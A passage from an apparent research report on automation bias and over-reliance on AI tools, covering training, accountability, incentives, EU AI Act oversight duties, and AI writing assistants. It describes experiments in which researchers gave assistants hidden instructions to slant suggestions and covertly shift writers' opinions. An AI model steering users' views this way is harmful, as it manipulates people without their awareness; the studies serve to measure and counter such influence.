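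The 16-point reduction may be too optimistic because it comes from one task and covers only the first of two choices. For the whole decision, the reduction in that experiment was four points. At that rate, forcing on all 100 suggestions would take 33 minutes and save everyone 12. Forcing on only the ten riskiest would take 3.3 minutes and save about seven, which is still worthwhile for the publisher but no longer for the editor herself.

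Delaying or withholding only the risky suggestions requires a way to identify them. The software needs a confidence score that is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, and some measure of how much damage an error would do, so that a drug dose gets more attention than a page number.

The designer must also know whether the editor is likely to get the right answer if she thinks again. If she can't judge a certain kind of reference any better than the software can, the extra step will only waste her time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest predicting how well the person and the AI will do together on each case, using the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. A publisher could get more direct evidence by having editors answer before seeing the tool's suggestion on a small random sample of references, and recording where they are right and the tool is wrong.

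Even a well-chosen step may lose its effect as people get used to it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. After a few months, an editor may type the year from the manuscript just to get past the screen. The publisher could detect this in the software's records, because her first answers would come faster and contain more errors.

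## Whether training, incentives and accountability help

A publisher that buys its reference-checking software usually can't change when the suggestions appear or how they look. It can still train its editors, make them answerable for errors, have a second editor check the same reference list, or reward accuracy, all of which researchers have tried.

### Telling people about automation bias

The second experiment in Skitka's NASA report used the same simulated flight task and monitoring aid as the first, with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the experimenters told everyone that the aid was fallible and the instruments were not. They then gave three groups different instructions. They told one group that it could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that it had to. The third group also had to check every directive, but the experimenters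 first explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and taught the group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 (64%) |
| "You must check" | 3.31 (55%) |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

The fullest training cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Skitka reports that it also did significantly better than the order to check, but her standard deviations cast doubt on this. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the difference between the two conditions, 0.72 directives, has a margin of error of almost one directive. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the fullest training worked, but much weaker evidence that explaining the bias added anything to the order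 to check.

Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. It made no difference, which fits the doubts about fixed disclaimers.

None of the training reduced omission errors, although the third group had learned to watch the instruments even when the aid was silent. This is probably because a wrong directive appears on the screen, where it can remind people of the warning, and they can check it with one glance at a gauge. When the aid doesn't announce an event, nothing prompts the student to check, so the student has to keep scanning every instrument while steering. Similarly, a talk about automation bias might persuade Anna to open the article when the software proposes a new publication year. But to catch a wrong author in an unmarked entry, she would have to check all the unmarked entries, which is the work the software was supposed to save her.

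The students also began the test soon after their training, so the benefit may not last. Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either, since the physicians in Qazi's first trial followed planted errors after 20 hours of it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's result agrees with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six wrong directives.

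### Letting people meet the failures

Experiencing a tool's mistakes seems to work better than being told about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two approaches in a study of 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran the simulated life-support system that Manzey also used in his 2012 study, with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. All learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

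During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students but failed to announce two of them for the other half. Students in the second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had done, so they found out about both misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid didn't announce the tenth or the thirteenth, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

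| | Only warned | Met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Exposure reduced the kind of error that Skitka's training did not affect. The percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. By the second unannounced fault, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others. They had by then experienced a miss themselves and apparently learned the same lesson from it. The advantage of training is that people can learn this lesson where a mistake does no harm.

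The lesson didn't carry over to the aid's diagnoses. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, the team had put wrong diagnoses into the training instead. Students who saw these errors in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing.

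People therefore seem to judge each function of a tool separately, which is the specificity of trust that Lee and See recommend. An editor who has caught the software proposing wrong years has learned something about how reliable its suggestions are, but little about whether it misses errors in the entries it leaves unmarked. Training has to include both wrong suggestions and missed errors.

More checking doesn't guarantee fewer errors. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment had opened all the information that contradicted it. Manzey's later study gives some evidence that seeing the system fail also reduces commission errors, since students who had seen one early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis less often.

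A publisher could copy this design cheaply. A practice set of 50 references might contain three wrong suggestions and three errors the software missed, and the trainer would show each editor which of the six she had let through. The mistakes should come from the software's real failures, including author names it handles badly. The publisher should also count how many correct suggestions editors reject after the training, which Bahner and colleagues did not measure, because editors who have just seen six failures in 50 references might expect far too many in their ordinary work.

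### Accountability

Training gives people a reason to doubt the tool, but they may know that it makes mistakes and still have no personal reason to check its output. Accountability, the expectation that they may have to justify their decisions to someone else, could give them one.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers varied how accountable they made the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they reanalysed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

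The study doesn't establish that managers should cultivate a feeling of responsibility instead of imposing rules, because pilots weren't randomly assigned to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as responsible, in which case making a careless pilot feel responsible might change nothing. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier series of studies with two groups of participants, also reported its results in terms of who perceived themselves as accountable.

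By contrast, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. One plausible explanation is that airline pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and could lose their licences, so a researcher's request adds little, while students doing a simulated flight for course credit have much less at stake. If so, holding people accountable should help most where they currently face no consequences for errors. Copy editors may be closer to the students than to the pilots in this respect.

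Participants in the 2000 experiment were accountable for accuracy, or for performance that included it. Many workplaces measure speed instead. An editor who has to explain why she finished only 60 references today will accept suggestions more quickly, and telling her she is also "responsible for quality" won't do much if nobody looks at the errors.

The earlier checking formula shows how strong the incentive would have to be. In that example, a published error took up 60 minutes of people's time in total, ten of them the editor's. At a 10% error rate, with an 80% chance of catching an error, a four-minute check is worthwhile for her only if an error is as bad for her as losing at least 4 / (0.10 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. Accountability could supply the missing 40 minutes' worth of incentive. At a 5% error rate, the threshold rises to 100 minutes, which is more than the total time lost to an error.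 An editor who feared blame enough to check everything at that rate would use more of the publisher's time than the errors would.

Blame can also push people towards the opposite mistake of rejecting correct suggestions. If an editor has to answer for each wrong suggestion she accepts but never for a right one she rejects, her safest policy is to reject any suggestion she doesn't have time to check. A fair review would sample both the suggestions she accepted and the ones she rejected.

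Reviews held long after the event can also be distorted by false memories. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see. Carla might sincerely but wrongly tell her manager that the title page gave the year the software proposed. If the publisher wants to know what its editors relied on, it should have them record the evidence as they decide.

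### A second person

The pairs in Skitka's experiment provide the best test of whether a colleague helps. One student in each pair, the pilot, steered and pressed all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for noticing events.

The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals and found no significant difference in their errors. Participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong directives. If two people erred at those rates and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time and follow the same wrong directive about 29% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect gains of that size. In the published account, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick write that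 teams and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error. According to Skitka's report, a companion study at NASA found that automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of real pilots, though it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Skitka considers social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In one study she cites, groups of three made more than twice as many mistakes as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. If two pilots each assume the other is watching the gauges, both will watch them less.

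The two students' errors were also unlikely to be independent, because they looked at the same screen and either both received the same prompt or neither received one. The co-pilot was also busy with multiplication, and could prevent an error only by speaking up before the pilot responded. The experiment didn't measure how much each of these factors contributed.

If two editors check the same reference list together with the software's verdicts in front of them, the second may add very little. A publisher could instead have the second editor work alone, without seeing the verdicts or the first editor's answers, so that she can't rely on either. This requires a full unaided check, so it makes sense only for a sample of the work or for entries where an error would be serious. Nobody in the crew experiment worked this way, so the benefit is inferred from how the pairs failed.

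### Payment and immediate feedback

In their third study, Shaw and Nave tried to make people think harder about the puzzles described earlier. They recruited 450 people online, who could consult the chatbot on every puzzle except one. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they saw whether each answer was right as soon as they submitted it. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

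| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with the chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with the chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. People rejected wrong answers twice as often and also accepted right ones slightly more often. Few of the design changes in earlier sections improved both.

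With payment and feedback, people also became much better at solving the puzzles by themselves. Without these incentives, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points from the unaided level, and a right one raised it by 26.1. With them, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 18.7 points and a right one raised it by only 16.8. The chatbot therefore had to be right more than 53% of the time to improve accuracy overall, up from 31%. It was right half the time, so participants who received payment and feedback did no better with it (63.3%) than without it (64.2%), while the others gained about seven points.

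These comparisons are rough, because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. But they suggest that payment and feedback mainly improved people's own reasoning, and that access to a wrong answer still hurt their performance at least as much as before. Even the motivated group accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers it consulted.

Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the study can't separate their effects. Payment alone helped only a little in Marcoccia's film experiments. Feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. It may also have taught them that the puzzles were full of traps. Testing which matters more would require one group with payment only and another with feedback only.

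Ordinary work seldom provides feedback like this. The researchers could mark each answer at once because they already knew the right one, but a publisher that knew the right year for every reference wouldn't need software to check it. When an editor lets a wrong year through, a reader may notice it two years later, or nobody may. Any complaint probably goes to the author or the journal, and the editor never hears of it. She hears even less about correct suggestions she rejected, because a reference she left wrong looks like any other.

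Seeded errors can supply some of the missing feedback. If the publisher plants two errors in every 100 references, it already knows the answers and can tell the editor immediately whether she caught them. An editor who handles 100 references a day would get about 40 results in a month of 20 working days. Based on Bahner's findings, the publisher should make some of the planted errors wrong suggestions and others mistakes that the software leaves unmarked. It should also tell her about a few correct suggestions she rejected, so that she doesn't learn to reject suggestions by default. Because this feedback trains the editor, her results will no longer show how editors behave without it. To measure behavior with and without feedback, the publisher needs a second group of editors who get none until the end of the test.

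### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in recruitment, credit assessment and education, as well as some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to stay alert to automation bias, described as a "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it.

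The duty applies to the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must supply the system in a way that makes this awareness possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The page does not mention automation bias.

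Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they argue that its focus on providers doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface, while the deployer decides how many cases a person handles in a day and what happens to her if she misses an error. The research on accountability and feedback concerns such decisions by deployers.

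These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

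The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It adds that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. Some tools now in use may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

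A publisher's reference checker would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk category, but organisations that use AI still have a broader duty on AI literacy. They used to have to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now must take measures to support its development, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Role-specific training would count, so a practice set of the software's real mistakes could also help meet the duty.

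The evidence supports awareness only as a partial remedy. Skitka's bias training covered almost exactly what people should know under Article 14. A single session reduced commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. Article 14's wording also fits commission errors better, because it refers to relying on a system's output, and omission errors arise when the system gives no output. A provider that only put a paragraph about automation bias in its manual would offer less than Skitka's students received. Adding practice cases in which the system gives wrong advice and misses problems would have better support, though that evidence comes from small experiments with engineering students.

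Article 14 requires more than awareness in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate. The crew experiment suggests that separate verification matters a great deal, because two officers who look at the system's match together could easily repeat the pairs' mistakes.

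Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the awareness requirement could be easily enforced. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a court would need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often unknown. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Such a standard could require seeded tests, in which the right answers are known, and separate reporting of omission and commission errors. A provider would then have to show how its training had changed people's decisions, and a signed statement that they had read the warning would not be enough.

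## Over-reliance on AI writing assistants

If an editor accepts a wrong publication year, anyone with the article can confirm the mistake. Most sentences, however, have no single right version. Suppose Dana, who writes for the publisher's newsletter, asks an AI assistant for a paragraph about the drug trial from the earlier example. The assistant writes, "This breakthrough drug cut the average hospital stay by four days." The number is false, because the average reduction was one day. But whether the drug is a breakthrough is a matter of opinion. Dana might have called it promising, or started with a patient's story instead of the drug.

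Only the false number is clearly a case of over-reliance. If Dana keeps the word "breakthrough", no answer key can show that she should have changed it. Testers can only ask whether she, or people like her, would have written it without the assistant. The three problems in her paragraph therefore need different measures:

| What goes wrong | In Dana's paragraph | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
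| A false claim stays in the text | "Four days" | The share of seeded false claims left in the finished text, compared with how often people writing alone make the same mistakes |
| The writer's stated view shifts | "Breakthrough" | Independent ratings of the opinion in the text and a later survey of the writer, both compared with people writing alone |
| The assistant replaces the writer's style or reasoning | The opening and the order of the points | The share of the text that came from the assistant, the similarity between different people's texts, and whether the writer can explain the argument without looking at it |

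Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, calculate the assistant's share of a text as follows:

share of AI text = characters kept from suggestions / all characters in the finished text

They call this "AI reliance", but a high value isn't necessarily over-reliance. A request for leave could be 80% AI text and say exactly what the writer wanted. The share of AI text also differs from the share of suggestions people accept. Participants in their experiment accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, yet the assistant supplied 53% of the text in the average Indian participant's essay and 42% in the average American's. A publisher that recorded only the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that its writers were ignoring the tool.

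Readers' impressions are another possible measure. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic difference in how people perceive a writer and her opinions because she used AI. Dana's readers might think she is more enthusiastic about the drug than she really is, even if her own view hasn't changed.

### Suggestions that favour one side

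In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with one group and against it with the other. Afterwards, 500 other people judged which side each sentence took.

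People writing alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it was good, and those whose assistant criticised it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it was bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, and the share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

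The writers' own opinions shifted less than the opinions in their texts. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted writers' opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, compared with about 0.5 for the opinions in the texts.

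Paid participants might have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted the opinions in the text by 0.38 among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose how long to spend, so it's unclear whether haste made them more open to influence or accepting suggestions made them faster. But even the slower writers were affected, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

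Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Dana may therefore find a slanted suggestion hardest to question when it supports her view.

A change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, because the assistant may have offered a good argument the writer hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect. If arguments had gradually convinced people, their texts should have moved further towards the assistant's side as they wrote, but the difference was already there in the first sentence. This evidence is indirect, since one good argument at the start could have produced the same result. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed account of how suggestions introduce new ideas into a text.

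### Warning the writer

A later study by the same group, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of the arguments more directly. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant.

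On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. New information therefore can't fully explain the shift, unless people read the list less carefully than the suggestions.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants with the assistant who accepted none of its words. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this subgroup could differ from those who wrote alone. But the difference would probably make the shift look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none should, if anything, have started further from its position.

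If reading a suggestion is enough to influence someone, rejecting it offers limited protection. Dana could delete "breakthrough" and still come to think more highly of the drug. The share of AI text in her writing would be zero, so only a survey or a rating of the opinions she expressed could detect the change.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone didn't.

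The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Accounts of the wording differ. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. But Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team had told people the AI would be, or had been, biased.

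The result surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Warnings may work better there because a warned reader can check a false claim, whereas a writer who knows her assistant is slanted still doesn't know what she would have thought without it. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may have to appear beside each slanted suggestion, but her team has not tested this.

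In both studies, the researchers made the assistant one-sided and measured opinions only over a short period. The results show what a slanted assistant can do, but they don't establish how slanted ordinary assistants are. *IssueBench* (2025) can help measure that. It combines 212 political issues, each phrased in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, to make about 2.5 million prompts. Before choosing an assistant, a publisher could run the prompts on topics it covers. This would measure the slant of the assistant's text, but not how far the publisher's writers would follow it.

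### Suggestions that make people write alike

An assistant can also change a text without favouring either side of a debate. Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and the fourth was an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 65 of the 118 participants suggestions of up to ten words.

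The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but their descriptions became more general. One person writing about Diwali without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with the assistant also mentioned lamps, but ended with gifts, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth".

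The researchers measured the change in two ways:

- On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it.
- A statistical model that guessed whether an essay's author was Indian or American was right 90.6% of the time without the assistant and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian".

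The emails contained no favourite foods or festivals, so the assistant must have changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. It also influenced Indian participants more, moving them 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided style, while Americans moved 0.12 towards the Indians'.

The similarity result is less certain than the paper's statistics imply, because the thousands of comparisons reused essays from only 118 people. The measures also don't show whether writers welcomed the changes. An Indian employee, for example, might want her email to sound like an American colleague's. To find out, researchers would have to ask her which version she would prefer to send.

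The assistant did save time. Indian participants averaged 180 seconds per piece with it and 278 without it, and Americans averaged 161 and 232. The researchers didn't measure overall quality, but they did check grammar, and errors fell significantly only in the American essays. The time saved is also small compared with the time it takes to check factual writing. If Dana spent four minutes checking a single claim, as in the earlier examples, she would lose more than twice the time the assistant had saved on one of these short pieces.

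### Describing the assistant's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would use less of an assistant's text after seeing a description of its values. The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the United States, each wrote two short pieces with suggestions from GPT-4o, on topics similar to those in Agarwal's experiment.

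To describe the assistant's values, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and showed the answers as charts. For example, one chart showed how important family, work and religion were in its answers. Participants also answered the same questions themselves, either before or after writing. In the table, "AI text" is the assistant's average share of the finished text:

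| Before writing, participants | AI text, India | AI text, US | Similarity between essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions, saw no charts | 51% | 22% | 0.53 |
| Saw the charts only | 36% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the charts | 41% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Answered the questions, then saw their answers beside the AI's | 38% | 18% | 0.60 |

The share of AI text was 20% lower on average across the three groups that saw charts than in the group that didn't. But only the group that saw the charts without first answering the questions had a statistically significant reduction, from 36% to 24% with both countries combined. Its essays also became less alike, while those in the other two chart groups were more alike than the essays of people who saw no charts.

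The significant result may not be due to the charts alone. People who saw no charts answered 15 questions about their own values before writing, while the chart group that produced the significant result answered them afterwards. A fairer test compares people who all answered the questions first, only some of whom then saw the charts. In that comparison, the charts had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

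The analysis also seems to treat each participant's two essays as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If the shares of AI text in a person's two essays had a correlation of 0.5, the main result would narrowly miss the paper's threshold for significance.

Most of the assistant's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so people can't have used the charts mainly to spot slanted text. The charts may have been a general reminder that the assistant had a slant. Participants used less AI text but didn't accept a significantly smaller share of suggestions, so they may have added more of their own words or edited what they accepted. The study's advertisement had also invited them to contribute personal stories, which gave them a reason to add their own words. Their requests for leave stayed vague in every group.

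Gao and colleagues don't report whether the charts slowed people down, and they didn't measure the quality of the writing. A publisher therefore can't tell whether the charts would help its writers produce a better newsletter or only make them spend longer on it. They also didn't test whether the charts kept the assistant from shifting people's opinions. In Williams-Ceci's study, participants' opinions shifted even when they accepted no suggested text, so using less AI text doesn't show that people are less influenced by the assistant.

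### Reasoning and memory

The amount of AI text is also a poor measure of whether a writer has thought the argument through. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said they spent less time gathering information and producing text, and more time verifying and adapting the AI's output.

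The survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. They may have trusted it most on routine tasks that needed little thought. The researchers also didn't measure how well people reasoned or whether their work contained errors. Reported effort may not reflect either, since someone can find a mistake with little effort or miss it after puzzling over a paragraph.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 participants into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither, while scalp sensors recorded the brain's electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, compared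 with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

The difference in quoting is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it may only mean that people remember their own sentences better than sentences they accepted from the tool. It doesn't show that ChatGPT users had lost the ability to write or reason. Their lower connectivity could also mean that they composed less, which is the purpose of the tool. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided were given it. With about nine people in each condition, the experiment can't establish lasting harm.

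In a comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues welcomed the research but called for more cautious conclusions. They questioned the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and whether others could reproduce the results, and pointed out inconsistencies in the reporting.

A publisher can test whether its writers understand their own articles without using brain recordings. An editor could take away Dana's text and ask her why the trial supports the article's main claim and what the strongest objection is. If she can't answer, the assistant has probably replaced some of her reasoning, however much or little of the text it wrote. Testing writers who worked without the assistant would show how many people forget such details anyway.

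### A draft with 20 factual claims

Suppose Dana asks for a full article, and the assistant's draft contains 20 claims that she could check, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, a draft will contain one error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

About 64% of drafts therefore contain an error, although 95% of the claims are right. If errors cluster, for example because the assistant misread one source and took several claims from it, fewer drafts will contain an error, but those that do will contain more. In the extreme case, one draft in 20 would be entirely wrong and the rest entirely correct. An editor who sampled five drafts would then probably find no errors.

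Dana could accept the whole draft, accept it sentence by sentence, or write the article herself and then ask the assistant for criticism. To compare the results, suppose that:

- Checking a claim against its source takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors.
- Without checking, Dana catches 20% of errors as she reads each sentence. People in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected about that share of the chatbot's wrong answers.
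- When she writes the article herself, 5% of her own claims are wrong.
- As a critic, the assistant correctly disputes half of her errors but also wrongly disputes 5% of her correct claims.

| Method | Average errors left | Chance of at least one | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the whole draft | 1.0 | 64% | None |
| Accept sentence by sentence without checking | 0.8 | 56% | None |
| Accept sentence by sentence and check every claim | 0.2 | 18% | 80 minutes |
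| Write first and accept every criticism | 1.45 | 78% | None |
| Write first and check each disputed claim | 0.6 | 46% | 6 minutes |

Accepting one sentence at a time makes little difference unless Dana checks the claims. If she checked every claim in a complete draft, she would get the same 18%. Approving each sentence gives her 20 occasions to check, but people may not use them. Of the suggestions Agarwal's participants rejected, they dismissed 69% within half a second. The share of all suggestions they accepted rose from 9% in the first third of a piece to 16% in the last. They may have become less careful, or the suggestions may have improved as the assistant had more text to work from.

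Even a careful writer will find it hard to produce an article with no errors. Dana would have to catch about 95% of the errors to bring the chance that any remain below 5%. Checking every claim at this error rate also takes more time than it saves, according to the earlier checking formula.

Asking for criticism directs Dana's attention to a few claims. About a third of the disputed claims would be real errors, so six minutes of checking would save 24 minutes if each published error again takes up an hour. But if she accepted every criticism, she would introduce more errors than she removed. The method also depends on her initial accuracy. If 10% of her own claims were wrong, she would still have 1.2 errors after checking the disputed ones, more than in the assistant's unchecked draft. Writing the article herself also takes time that isn't included in the table.

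Writing first might have another advantage that the calculation leaves out. If Dana doesn't know how long patients stayed in hospital, she can leave a gap and look it up, while an assistant's draft may fill the gap with a plausible number. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, "I don't know" answers dropped, which suggests that writers using an assistant would leave fewer gaps, but this is only an inference.

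Writing first could also protect Dana's views and style, because she would have chosen her position and wording before seeing the assistant's. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the original idea is his. His team's experiments didn't test this habit. The assistant's criticism might still shift Dana's opinion afterwards.

### Design choices and where the evidence comes from

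Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most remedies for over-reliance on decisions instead of writing. The table separates the two kinds of evidence:

| Design choice | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn people that the assistant is biased | Tested in writing | No reduction in the shift in opinions |
| Show the assistant's values before people write | Tested in writing | Less AI text, but significant in only one of three versions |
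| List arguments before people write instead of suggesting text as they type | Tested in writing | A smaller shift in opinions |
| Ask a question about the AI's plan after people see a draft | Tested in writing | No clear improvement over a plain button |
| Have people write first, as a form of cognitive forcing | Inferred from decision tasks | Mixed results |
| Show a source passage beside each factual claim | Inferred from mazes and fact-checking | Promising when checking is quick |
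| Mark doubtful numbers | Inferred from a search task | Fewer wrong choices when the marks tracked errors |

The recommendations about source passages and marks probably carry over best to false claims. Checking "four days" against a trial report is much the same whether the number appears in a verdict, a search result or a draft, although the assistant may also have invented the reference to the report. Neither design would help Dana decide whether "breakthrough" is her own opinion, because no source passage can show what she would have thought without the assistant.

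For opinions and style, a publisher would have to run its own test. It could ask half its writers to note their position and main points before opening the assistant, and let the other half start with a draft. Editors who didn't know which method each writer had used could rate the articles' quality and count the errors. The publisher should also record the total time, and survey both groups' opinions before the assignment and again a few weeks later.

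## Over-reliance on AI search and citation tools

Dana can check "four days" against the trial report only if the report exists. Many writers now get both their text and their references from AI, so the reference itself may be wrong. Suppose the publisher receives a review article about the hospital drug, and its author collected the 60 references with a deep-research tool, which runs many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations.

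### Three questions about a citation

An editor who wants to know whether a citation is sound has to answer three questions:

| Question | How the article could fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | It cites a trial that nobody ever ran | A search for the title, authors and year |
| Does it say what the article claims? | It cites the real trial for a four-day reduction, but the trial found one day | Reading the relevant passage in context |
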